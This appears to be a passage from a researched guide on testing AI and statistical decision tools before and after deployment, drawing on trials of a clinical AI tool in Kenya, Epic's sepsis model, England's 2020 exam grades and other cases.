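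The harmful advice appeared in the final notes of 67 of the 115 visits (58%). The tool's advice removed or reduced a risk in only 118 of the 547 visits (22%) where the clinician's first notes contained one. Agweyu and colleagues conclude that clinicians were much more likely to act on harmful advice than on helpful advice. The comparison may exaggerate the difference, because a wrong prescription that the tool endorses stays in the notes unless the clinician removes it, while reducing a risk requires the clinician to make a change. Still, in 362 visits clinicians kept to a risky plan although the tool had given them helpful guidance.

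### The redesigned tool and its hidden twin

Penda rebuilt the tool so that clinicians no longer had to ask for its advice. The second version checks the notes whenever a clinician finishes an important field. A green tick means no concerns, a yellow bell offers advice, and a red alert opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda gave this version to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics and ran it hidden for the other half. Korom and colleagues report 39,849 visits, although their two groups add up to 39,579.

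Within weeks, Penda could tell from the hidden alerts that clinicians who saw alerts were doing little about them, because both groups ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved. Penda made the software faster, appointed a champion in each clinic, and showed clinicians how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their colleagues. By the end of the study, the share of visits ending with an unresolved red alert was 20% for clinicians who saw the alerts and still 40% for those who didn't.

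A panel of 108 physicians then rated the notes of 5,666 randomly chosen visits without knowing that the study involved an AI tool. The table shows results for March and April, after the first month of familiarisation. The error rates are calculated from the published reductions.

| Type of error | Without the tool | With the tool | Relative reduction (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History-taking | 28% | 19% | 32% (22% to 41%) |
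| Choice of tests | 35% | 31% | 10% (1% to 19%) |
| Diagnosis | 35% | 29% | 16% (7% to 24%) |
| Treatment | 57% | 49% | 13% (7% to 18%) |

The physicians often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error, with a kappa between 0.22 and 0.29. Random disagreement affects both groups alike, so it would normally make a real difference between them look smaller rather than create a false one.

A more serious problem is that the physicians saw only the notes. By the end of the study, clinicians with the tool wrote about 600 characters per visit, against 490 for those without it. If two clinicians both tell a patient when to come back but only one writes it down, the other appears to have made an error. Some of the improvement may therefore reflect fuller notes rather than better care.

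Only clinicians with the tool received the coaching, so the results also reflect the combined effect of the two. In the first month, before the campaign, treatment errors were only 4% lower with the tool, a difference that could be due to chance. Visits with the tool also took longer, with a median of 16.4 minutes compared with 13.0 without it. OpenAI paid for the study and took part in the analysis.

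Penda phones patients eight days after a visit, and about 60% did not answer. Of those who did, 3.8% in the group with the tool and 4.3% in the other group said they were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be chance. Outcomes that depend on what patients do next may also mislead. Patients who had received inappropriate medication were less likely to seek care elsewhere (7.9%) than those who had received only appropriate medication (12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. Similarly, a family's silence would not prove to the charity that the family's problem was solved.

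The study also shows that hiding the tool's output can put patients at risk. A young adult in the comparison group came in with chest pain and later died. The tool had raised several red alerts that the clinician could not see. An infant in the group whose clinicians were meant to see the alerts also died after red alerts, early in the rollout, when they did not reliably appear on screen. Staff reported 12 safety incidents in all, and Penda's reviewers found none in which the tool's advice had created a new danger.

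### The randomised trial

Only a trial that followed patients closely could show whether fewer errors found in patient records meant better health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports such a trial, run in all 16 clinics from April to July 2025 with 9,691 patients. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to work with the tool and the rest to work with it switched off.

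The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included coming back with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned transfer to a hospital or emergency department, and harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. Research assistants made follow-up calls on days 3 and 14 without knowing which group each patient was in, and two physicians independently judged each reported event.

The table gives odds ratios, which are the odds of an event with the tool divided by the odds without it. The odds are the chance that the event happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A ratio below 1 favours the tool for failures and serious events, and a ratio above 1 favours it for the quality of notes.

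| Outcome | Without the tool | With the tool | Adjusted odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment failure | 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) | 102 of 4,693 (2.2%) | 0.77 (0.55 to 1.08) |
| Death or hospital admission | 17 (0.4%) | 14 (0.3%) | 0.77 (0.30 to 1.94) |
| Appropriate diagnosis in the notes | – | – | 1.74 (1.28 to 2.36) |
| Appropriate treatment plan in the notes | – | – | 1.71 (1.25 to 2.34) |

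A panel of Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool, and judged the notes clearly better from those who did. But the researchers found no difference in how clinicians prescribed antibiotics for fever or drugs for malaria, or in how they treated high blood pressure. These comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a modest improvement. Spending on antibiotics was 15 US cents lower per patient with the tool, which cost four cents per patient to run.

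The trial was large enough to detect a drop in treatment failure from 2% to 1%, but not a smaller improvement. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that they would have needed more than 100,000 patients to detect a modest effect on deaths and hospital admissions. They decided not to extend the trial.

### Why the crude and adjusted figures point different ways

Slightly more patients had a treatment failure with the tool (2.2%) than without it (2.0%), which gives a crude odds ratio of 1.08. After adjustment for differences in underlying failure rates between clinics and between clinicians, the ratio was 0.77, meaning lower odds of failure with the tool. The most likely reason for the reversal is that the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. At Zimmerman, the busiest clinic, 1,088 patients saw a clinician with the tool and 401 saw one without. At Pipeline the numbers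 were 90 and 585, and at Kawangware 329 and 24.

In an invented example, a tool cuts failures by a fifth at each of two clinics, but most of the patients treated with it are at the clinic with harder cases. When the clinics' results are combined, the failure rate can therefore be higher with the tool than without it.

| | Without the tool | With the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, milder cases | 30 of 3,000 (1.0%) | 8 of 1,000 (0.8%) |
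| Clinic B, harder cases | 40 of 1,000 (4.0%) | 96 of 3,000 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 70 of 4,000 (1.8%) | 104 of 4,000 (2.6%) |

Agweyu and colleagues do not explain the reversal or publish failure rates for each clinic, so nobody can confirm that this is what happened. Differences between individual clinicians may also have contributed. The researchers' estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them, so the 14 are not separate confirmations.

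The adjusted figure is still the better guide, because comparing patients within the same clinic is fairer than comparing them across clinics. It is also uncertain, with a plausible range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

Anyone who read only one account of the trial could easily get the wrong impression. The University of Birmingham's press release, *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, gives only the crude percentages. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in failures but omits the crude percentages. Both say that the difference was not statistically significant.

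If the charity has several offices, it can avoid some of this trouble by randomizing separately in each one. Penda's earlier study split the clinicians within each clinic, but the trial's report mentions no such balancing.

### What the red alerts showed

The physicians' panel also examined 1,000 of the tool's red alerts from the trial.

| Panel's rating of the advice | Alerts |
|---|---|
| Definitely safe and appropriate | 494 |
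| Mostly safe and appropriate | 424 |
| Neutral | 40 |
| Somewhat unsafe or inappropriate | 31 |
| Unsafe and inappropriate | 11 |

The panel therefore considered 42 alerts, or 4.2%, unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The 95% interval runs from about 3% to 6%.

Clinicians followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel thought their response was unjustified in 716 cases. Even if all 232 rejections were among them, clinicians had followed the advice at least in part in the other 484. In most of those, they had probably followed only part of a sound recommendation. A charity that records only whether caseworkers accepted or overrode a flag would miss this kind of failure.

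A review of red alerts can't reveal dangers that triggered no alert, but the earlier study gives some idea of them. Physicians found a treatment error in 68% of visits where the tool's last signal on treatment was red and in 34% where it was green. The signal is therefore informative, but clinicians would be wrong to assume that green means the treatment is free of errors.

### How safe is "safe"?

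In their summary, Agweyu and colleagues describe the tool as safe and conclude that any benefit to patients is probably modest. Reviewers attributed none of the 33 deaths and hospital admissions during the trial to the tool. But the researchers warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harm and did not establish that care with the tool was as safe as care without it.

The second statement deserves more weight than the first. No such event occurred among 4,693 patients, which puts the upper limit on the rate at about one in 1,600. At that rate, Penda's roughly 400,000 visits a year would include about 260 serious events. The true number may well be zero, and the tool may also prevent harm, but the trial can't establish either.

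Bilal Mateen, the trial's senior author, called the findings "reassuring but also sobering" in the press release. His co-author Alastair Denniston pointed out that many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does, so even much better decisions may barely change the outcome. If he is right, the tool might help more with seriously ill patients, for whom decisions matter more. The researchers also suggest that Penda's regular audits and feedback had left less room for improvement than in weaker clinics. Both explanations are plausible, but a vendor could offer them after almost any disappointing trial, and only another trial could test them.

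### Better notes without better care in Nigeria

Both findings of better clinical decisions in Kenya came from physicians who read notes. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) designed a study that could distinguish better care from better notes. At two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, 21 community health workers examined 660 patients. For each patient, they wrote a care plan, received comments on it from a language model and revised it. Neither plan affected the patient's treatment. A physician then examined the same patient, decided on the treatment, and later rated both plans without knowing which was which.

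The health workers changed the prescriptions for 54% of patients and said in 95% of cases that the tool had helped them give better care, but the treating physicians saw almost no improvement. Academic doctors also used the written record to rate the plans for 59 patients. These patients were chosen mainly because the physicians had rated a plan as very harmful or had seen a big change between the two plans.

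| Who rated the plans | Plans with an error before the advice | Change after the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Treating physicians, 450 patients | 64% | 0.9 points lower (could be chance) |
| Treating physicians, 59 selected patients | 93% | 3.6 points lower (could be chance) |
| Academic doctors, the same 59 patients | 63% | 15.8 points lower |

The academic doctors may have been right. Much of the disagreement seems to concern patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure, and doctors with more training may have been better at judging the long-term benefit of treating it. But the treating physicians had met the patients and may have known better which treatments they would keep up.

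Laboratory test results give little support to the more favourable view of the AI advice. After reading it, health workers ordered fewer malaria tests that came back negative, but more unnecessary tests for urinary infection and anaemia. They did not detect significantly more cases of any of the three conditions. They followed about a third of the recommendations and were only slightly better than chance at picking those that brought their plan closer to the physician's, so the usual assurance that a person will filter out bad advice did not hold here.

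These results make it more likely that some of the Kenyan improvement was only in the notes, though the staff, the patients and the instructions to the model were different. They also give the charity a reason to phone a sample of families and find out how urgent their situation was, because a panel that reads only the case file may reward a caseworker for copying the tool's wording into it.

### Amsterdam stops a pilot

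Amsterdam built a model to decide which welfare applications its investigators should examine more closely. Investigations can involve bank statements and home visits, and the city wanted to conduct fewer of them, find real problems in a larger share, and avoid bias against vulnerable groups. *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, by the investigative newsroom Lighthouse Reports, follows the model from its training to its end.

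The city first ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship about 30% more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as those with a Western one. The figures for the original model show that whether this counts as bias depends on the measure used.

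| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Applicants it wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants by the measure in the second row, but harder on Dutch applicants by the measure in the third, because flags against them were more often wrong. When groups differ in how many applications really need investigation, correcting one measure generally makes another worse, so a fairness gate has to specify which measure it uses. The city chose the one in the second row because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

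The city then gave some past cases more weight in training and others less, and most of the difference between nationalities disappeared. In the summer of 2023 it let the model screen all incoming applications. The model now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than others, and women 22% more often than men. The number of investigations rose, and the share that found a problem barely changed. In November 2023 the city announced it was shelving the project.

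Part of the failure probably came from a cut-off that was too low for real applications. More than half of the training cases deserved investigation, while staff normally flagged about 7% of recipients. A higher cut-off could have reduced the number of flags. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain. Some of it could be chance, because there were only a few months of applications and Lighthouse Reports gives no margins of error for the group differences.

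The model screened every application, so the pilot had no comparison group to show whether staff working without it would also have flagged more people that summer.

Amsterdam's entry in the public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists the model as out of use but still describes it as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. These were expectations from before the pilot, and readers would not learn from the entry that the pilot had contradicted them. Even so, Amsterdam is a rare case of a government that tested a tool in public view, saw it fall short and stopped.

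### Advice that people ignore or cannot use

A tool can also fail because it changes few decisions. In the Dane County bail experiment, a judge saw the defendant's risk score in half the cases. In *Experimental evaluation of algorithm-assisted human decision-making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found that showing the score had little overall effect on the judge's decisions or on defendants' later behaviour. There were hints that it led to milder decisions for women and stricter ones for men with high scores, but the data were preliminary. Ben-Michael and colleagues later found that showing the score did not significantly improve the accuracy of the judge's bail decisions.

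Ignoring the score may have been sensible in that court, because relying on it alone would have led to more errors than the judge made. The experiment can't show what a better score would have achieved, and other judges might have responded differently.

Members of the public had the opposite problem, giving wrong answers despite consulting a tool that could produce the right ones. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked them to name a condition that could explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from treating themselves at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three chatbots or whatever source they would normally use. They also gave the same descriptions directly to the chatbots.

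| | Chatbots alone | People using a chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Named a relevant condition | 94.9% | under 34.5% |
| Chose the right level of care | 56.3% | under 44.2% |

People with a chatbot did no better than people without one. Many left out important symptoms when they described the problem, and some didn't adopt the chatbot's correct suggestions. The chatbots date from 2024, and current ones are far more capable and may ask better questions. But a test that gives the model a complete description would have missed this failure with any chatbot. If the charity's tool sorts messages that families write themselves, the charity should test it on those messages rather than on caseworkers' summaries.

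### Strong results on simulated cases

AI systems do much better in tests that replay past cases. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, 2026) compared Microsoft's MAI-DxO system with generalist physicians. Both worked through simulated cases step by step, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

| Simulated cases | MAI-DxO correct | Physicians correct |
|---|---|---|
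| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

These gaps are too large to dismiss, but they don't contradict the Kenyan trial. MAI-DxO is a newer and more elaborate system than AI Consult, the GPT-4o tool at Penda. It also worked alone, while AI Consult could help a patient only if a clinician read its advice and acted on it. Each simulated case also had a diagnosis to find, whereas many patients in a primary care clinic have an infection that will clear up by itself.

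Microsoft's study gives a hospital reason to test such a system on its own patients, but it doesn't show that the hospital's doctors would reach 80% by using it, because the study compared the system with doctors and did not test doctors using it. In Kenya, more than nine in ten of the red alerts were safe and appropriate or mostly so, but clinicians fully followed fewer than one in five. Much of that problem would have remained even with a more accurate model.

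### Why published trials look better than they should

Most published trials of medical AI report success. *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice* (Han, Acosta and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 86 trials, and 70 of them (81%) had a positive result on their main measure.

AI tools are probably not three times as likely as drugs to help patients. The main measure in these trials was usually diagnostic, such as how many growths a doctor found during a bowel examination, and diagnosis is easier to improve than a patient's health. The Kenyan trial would also count as a success on such a measure, since the notes contained better diagnoses. Most of the trials also took place at a single centre, often one with an unusual interest in the tool.

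Unpublished results are a further reason for doubt. In another sample, most completed studies had published no findings within three years. Researchers may just be slow, but they also have less reason to write up a tool that didn't work, and vendors have less reason to allow publication.

This could account for much of the 81%. Suppose researchers complete 200 trials and the tool succeeds in exactly half. If they publish 70 of the 100 successes and 16 of the 100 failures, 70 of the 86 published trials, or 81%, will be positive. Nobody knows the true publication rates, so this is only one possibility, but it could happen without anyone being dishonest.

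The Kenyan and Nigerian researchers entered their trials in public registries, so a record of each trial would exist even if its results were disappointing and never published. When a vendor presents a successful trial, the charity can search the registries for other trials of the same tool and ask what happened to them.

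## Failures found in tools already in use

A trial registry does not help find faults in a tool that came into wide use without a trial. Those faults may go unnoticed until a customer, regulator or journalist checks the tool, and by then thousands of people may have relied on its output.

### Epic's sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies software to more than half of US hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that estimates every 15 minutes how likely a patient is to develop sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat early. Epic had tested the model at three sites and reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

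Researchers at the University of Michigan then checked it on 38,455 stays in their own hospital. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) reports an AUC of 0.63. The table shows the results at a cut-off of 6, including some calculated from the published counts.

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
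| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, and only 12% of its alerts were correct. It flagged 843 patients with sepsis, but doctors had already treated most of them in time. The alerts identified 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, or one for every 38 patients flagged.

The gap between the two AUC figures comes mainly from how each analysis defined sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic counted a patient as having sepsis if the hospital had billed for it, and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened. The model also used antibiotic orders, so it could score well by detecting that a doctor had already begun treatment. The Michigan team excluded scores from after that point. Singh thought Epic's definition was of little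 use to hospitals or patients, though he did not call its analysis wrong.

A hospital could have learned this by running the tool silently for a few months, because the Michigan study needed only stored scores and patient records. But if the hospital had used Epic's definition, it could have arrived at the same overly favorable figure as Epic.

Results also varied between hospitals. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, found a pooled AUC of 0.65, with AUCs at individual hospitals between 0.54 and 0.72. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites outside studies with AUCs from 0.47, which is worse than guessing, to 0.83.

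In 2022 Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model, which each hospital can tune on its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions on 227,091 hospital visits.

| Range across four health systems | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.65 to 0.84 | 0.82 to 0.92 |
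| Precision at a recall of 60% | 7% to 14% | 13% to 26% |

The new version did better at every site, although at least 74% of its flags were still false alarms. The 60% recall excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model cannot score them reliably. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, and counting them as misses would lower recall to about 42%.

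Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, ran version 2 silently before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports an AUC of 0.85, 0.89 or 0.94, depending on which of three standard definitions of sepsis is used. The 0.89 figure includes many easy cases, because two thirds of the visits ended with the emergency department sending the patient home. Among admitted patients, the AUC was 0.75. Ordering a lactate test is a sign that a doctor already suspects sepsis, and the AUC was also 0.75 when the researchers kept only scores from before the first such order. A similar check in the comparison across four health systems lowered the AUC by only 0.01 to 0.03, so it is still unclear how well the model predicts sepsis before doctors suspect it. Neither study tested whether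 version 2 saves lives. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

### England's exam grades in 2020

When the pandemic closed schools in 2020, England cancelled its exams, including A levels, which largely determine university places. Ofqual, the exam regulator, asked teachers to estimate each student's grade and to rank the students in each subject. The estimates would have raised the share of A* grades, the highest, from 7.7% to 13.9%.

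Ofqual therefore used a model that took a school's recent results in a subject and adjusted them for how well the current year's students had done in earlier exams. The adjusted results set how many of each grade the school would receive, and the teachers' ranking determined which student got which grade.

Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* describes the backtest. Ofqual predicted the 2019 results using only data from earlier years, which guarded against leakage. But it had no teachers' rankings for 2019, so it ranked students by their actual exam marks, which the model would not have in 2020. In 51 of 55 A level subjects, more than 90% of predictions were within one grade of the actual result, excluding schools with fewer than ten students in the subject.

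A test that counts predictions within one grade as correct can miss errors that affect much of a class. Suppose a school's classes of 20 usually get two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. This year's class is better than its earlier exams suggest, and would have earned four As, eight Bs and eight Cs. The model predicts the usual grades. Ten of the 20 students get a grade too low, and some could lose a university place as a result, yet the predictions are 100% accurate to within one grade.

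Ofqual had evidence that schools' results fluctuate in this way. In its test on GCSE English language, an exam taken at 16, schools' real results changed more between 2018 and 2019 than the model's predictions did. Ofqual took the smaller changes in the predictions as a sign that the model would not widen gaps between groups, but they also meant that the model would miss some unusually good and bad years.

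Small classes got different treatment because Ofqual accepted that no statistical model could predict their grades reliably. It measured class size as

n = 1 / (0.5/this year's students + 0.5/past students)

and gave weight to the teachers' estimates if n was below 15. A class of eight with 24 past students has an n of 12, so the estimates counted. A class of 30 with 90 past students has an n of 45, so they did not. Two equally good students with equally generous teachers could therefore get different grades because of the size of their classes. Ofqual could not backtest this rule, since it had no comparable teachers' estimates from earlier years.

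Across all subjects, 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's estimate. The other 3.6% differed by two or more grades, which would be about 23,500 grades at the 2019 number of A level entries. Ofqual's *Annex Q* reports that the adjustments were of similar size across socio-economic groups, but some individual students still dropped two grades.

England abandoned the calculated grades within days, on 17 August (note on Ofqual's *Letter to Heads of Centre*, 2020). Students received the higher of the teacher's estimate and the calculated grade (Ofqual, *Summer 2020 results analysis*, 2020).

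*Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, the Office for Statistics Regulation's 2021 review of the models used to award exam grades in all four UK nations, found that the regulators had checked results mostly in aggregate and left individual problems to the appeals process. It described complaints about grades far below teachers' estimates as predictable. A silent run was impossible because there were no exam results to compare with. But Ofqual received the teachers' estimates in early June, so it had two months in which staff could have reviewed the cases where the model's grades differed most from those estimates. This would have exposed the problem but not solved it, because there were no exam papers to show which grade was right. According to the review, any model would have struggled to win public confidence in these circumstances. The review also raised the concern that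 public bodies would now avoid useful models too.

### Contract reviews at the US Department of Veterans Affairs

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) runs 170 hospitals and has tens of thousands of contracts. In early 2025 a presidential order gave agencies 30 days to review their contracts. Sahil Lavingia, a software engineer, joined the VA's review from the Department of Government Efficiency, a cost-cutting team then run by Elon Musk. On his second day he finished a tool that used OpenAI language models to label contracts "munchable", meaning the VA could cancel them, and it flagged more than 2,000.

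ProPublica, an investigative newsroom, obtained the tool's code and the list of contracts it flagged. The tool gave the models only the first 10,000 characters of each contract and no information about how the VA works. It valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, although some were worth as little as $35,000. It also flagged a contract to maintain ceiling lifts, which staff use to move patients safely, after failing to extract any information about it.

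ProPublica's reports mention no formal test before the tool was used. Lavingia and his colleagues looked at early results, but ProPublica found that the corrections they wrote into the prompt dealt only with contracts the tool had failed to flag, not with those it had flagged wrongly.

A very small backtest would have been enough to reveal the tool's errors. Someone could have compared 20 contract values with the government's public spending database. If a quarter of all the values were wrong, the chance of finding no error among those 20 would be 0.3%. Contract managers could also have judged 100 contracts without seeing the tool's output. Comparing their judgments with that output would have shown how often the tool flagged essential work.

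The harm is harder to establish than the errors. ProPublica identified at least two dozen flagged contracts that the VA had cancelled, including one to maintain a gene sequencing device for cancer research, but the VA may have cancelled some of them for other reasons. Lavingia said that people reviewed every contract before cancelling it and that he would never recommend simply following his code. The VA also described several rounds of staff review. Democratic members of a Senate committee later counted 655 cancelled contracts, and ProPublica reported that lawmakers had complained that the VA's lists were incomplete. Nobody has published a check of a random sample of the flags, so the tool's overall error rate is unknown.

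### Judging failures in hindsight

After a failure, it is easy to name a test that would have prevented it. The University of Melbourne's *Deployed worldwide. Validated nowhere*, which advertises a service for designing silent trials, states that such a trial would have identified the sepsis model's failures. It probably would have, if the hospital had chosen a good definition of sepsis. But a model can pass extensive tests and still fail in use, as the model from England's regulator did.

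Looking only at failures also makes a missing test seem more important than it may be. Suppose 100 organisations each deploy one tool without a silent run, and ten of the tools fail. Reporters who look into the failures find that none of the ten had a silent run, but neither did the 90 that worked. To judge whether the silent run helps, one would have to compare failure rates with and without it.

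Tools that work get less attention. Patel and colleagues also pooled outside evaluations of Epic's other models.

| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC from outside studies |
|---|---|---|
| Patient deterioration | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76 to 0.83 | 0.65 |
| End of life | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model performed almost exactly as Epic had reported, but the sepsis model became the famous one. Still, all five pooled figures were lower than Epic's, and that is a good reason for a hospital to run its own test.

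### Why a passed test expires

A tool that passes a sound test can still fail a year later, for example because the supplier has replaced the model. Even a better model can cause trouble if the customer keeps the old settings. With version 2 of the sepsis model, a cut-off score of 14 gave 60% recall at one health system, but another needed a cut-off of 37 for the same recall. A hospital therefore could not safely copy a cut-off from elsewhere or carry one over from version 1.

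The cases can change after a tool is put into use. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared the weeks before and after each health system's first Covid-19 patient. The share of patients with a sepsis alert on a given day rose from 9% to 21%. Daily alerts rose by 43%, even though the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan paused its alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported getting too many. The extra alerts took up nurses' time during an emergency, though some may have been correct, because the remaining patients were sicker on average. The study did not measure the alerts' accuracy.

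Staff change their behaviour too, sometimes in ways that make the tool look more accurate. The definition of sepsis in the four-system study requires a doctor to have ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both may itself cause the patient to meet the definition, and the alert then counts as correct. The researchers found no rise in recorded sepsis after the switch to version 2, so a large effect of this kind is unlikely.

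The people a tool assesses can adapt too. After Lavingia published his code, contractors wrote to ask how to avoid losing their contracts. If families learn that the word "bailiff" gets a quick reply from the housing charity, more of them will use it, and the word will become a weaker sign of urgency.

There is little research on how organisations handle such changes. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* found only 18 studies for its review of medical AI after development, and few of them monitored a tool in live use.

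### What to rerun after a change

How much the charity has to repeat depends on what changed.

| Change | What to rerun |
|---|---|
| New model or prompt | The backtest, including every dangerous error found so far; the choice of cut-off; a short silent run |
| New web form or data connection | The comparison of 50 old requests sent through the live system |
| New rules on what counts as urgent | The panel's judgements on the replay set, then the backtest |
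| New kinds of request | A panel check of recent requests, both flagged and unflagged |
| New staff or working routines | The test with deliberately wrong outputs |

Even a seemingly trivial change in the connection is worth testing, because a different image format was enough to make the infant kidney model no better than guessing.

When the supplier offers a new version, the charity can run both versions on the same requests and examine the requests on which they differ. Suppose the old version missed three of 60 urgent requests and the new one misses six. The new version finds two that the old one missed, but misses five that the old one found. If the versions were equally good, seven differences would split at least this unevenly 45% of the time, so the count alone is weak evidence that the new version is worse. With eight new misses and no improvements, the chance of such an uneven split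 would be under 1%. In either case, caseworkers should read the new misses, because one irreversible error may be reason enough to refuse the update.

The four health systems ran the old sepsis model silently after switching to the new one. Before switching, the charity can run the new version silently while keeping the old one live.

Some changes come without notice, so the charity should also count flags each week. At the middle cut-off, it expects between three and four. If flags arrive independently, ten or more in one week would happen by chance only about once in eight years, so the charity should investigate any such week. The tool could also flag the wrong requests at the usual rate, which the charity would discover only by regularly reading some unflagged requests.

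### Keeping some cases without the tool

Once everyone uses the tool, the charity has no comparison group left. It can create a small one by hiding the tool's output for whole weeks chosen at random, as in the pilot. Five weeks a year would cover about 115 requests. The tool keeps running in the background, and a senior caseworker continues the evening check from the silent run.

During these weeks, caseworkers decide without seeing the flags, which gives the charity a fresh benchmark as cases and staff change, and a record that the tool's advice has not influenced. If reading times have a standard deviation of four minutes, the smallest difference the charity could detect from a year of such weeks is about 1.1 minutes, or somewhat larger if requests in the same week resemble each other.

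The charity should plan these weeks before it relies on the tool. The four health systems could not test both sepsis models silently at the same time, because their clinicians already depended on the alerts.

Five weeks a year without the tool are too few to show whether it prevents dangerous errors. They would include only five or six urgent requests, so collecting 60 would take about ten years. These weeks also can't show how caseworkers would perform if they had never used the tool. If using it for the rest of the year has made caseworkers less attentive, they will do worse in the weeks without it, and the tool will seem more valuable than it is.

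## What organisations test in practice and what rules require

The best figures on how many organisations test their tools come from US hospitals, because the American Hospital Association surveys them every year about their technology. The survey's questions about testing are about predictive tools, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of sepsis or chance of missing an appointment.

### Hospitals that test on their own patients

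In the 2023 survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive tools. The University of Minnesota School of Public Health, summarising a study by Paige Nong and colleagues, reports that 61% of hospitals checked their tools for accuracy and 44% for bias. The 61% is probably the share that checked most or all of their tools, because in the same survey 80% of hospitals with such tools had checked the accuracy of at least a few and 63% had checked most or all. The trade publication Healthcare Dive therefore probably made hospitals look worse than they were when it wrote that "only 61%" had tested accuracy on their own data.

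*Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) reports figures from the 2024 survey for 1,752 hospitals with predictive tools.

| Check on the hospital's own data | Hospitals that did it for most or all tools |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | 65.6% |
| Bias | 52.9% |
| Monitoring after introduction | 53.3% |
| All three | 46.7% |
| None of the three | 32.6% |

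Only about a fifth of hospitals did just one or two of the checks, and most of the others did all of them or none. Testing seems to be becoming more common. Among hospitals whose tools run inside the patient record system, the share that checked most or all of those tools for bias rose from 44% in 2023 to 57% in 2024, and the share that did so for accuracy rose from 63% to 71%.

The 2024 figures for the same group of hospitals show who tests least.

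| Hospitals | Accuracy | Bias | Monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 100 beds | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 100 to 399 beds | 75% | 61% | 61% |
| 400 beds or more | 74% | 61% | 65% |
| Independent | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Part of a hospital group | 76% | 62% | 62% |

Belonging to a group makes far more difference than size to whether a hospital reports evaluating its AI tools. A group can employ one team of analysts for all its hospitals. The wording of the question may also explain part of the gap. The survey asked about evaluations using data from "your hospital or health system", so a small hospital could answer yes if its group had tested the tool on patients in another city. Such a test may not be enough, since health systems needed very different cut-offs for Epic's second sepsis model.

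Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* reports that hospitals with higher profit margins tested their models more often, as did those that built their own tools. The Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says* lists cost, a lack of skilled staff and the absence of any requirement or incentive among the reasons for skipping local tests.

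The survey can't show how good the tests were, because a hospital that checked a tool against 50 old records in an afternoon could give the same answer as one that ran it silently for six months. Also, one person answered for each hospital, only about half of hospitals responded, and 15% of those with predictive tools did not know whether anyone had checked accuracy.

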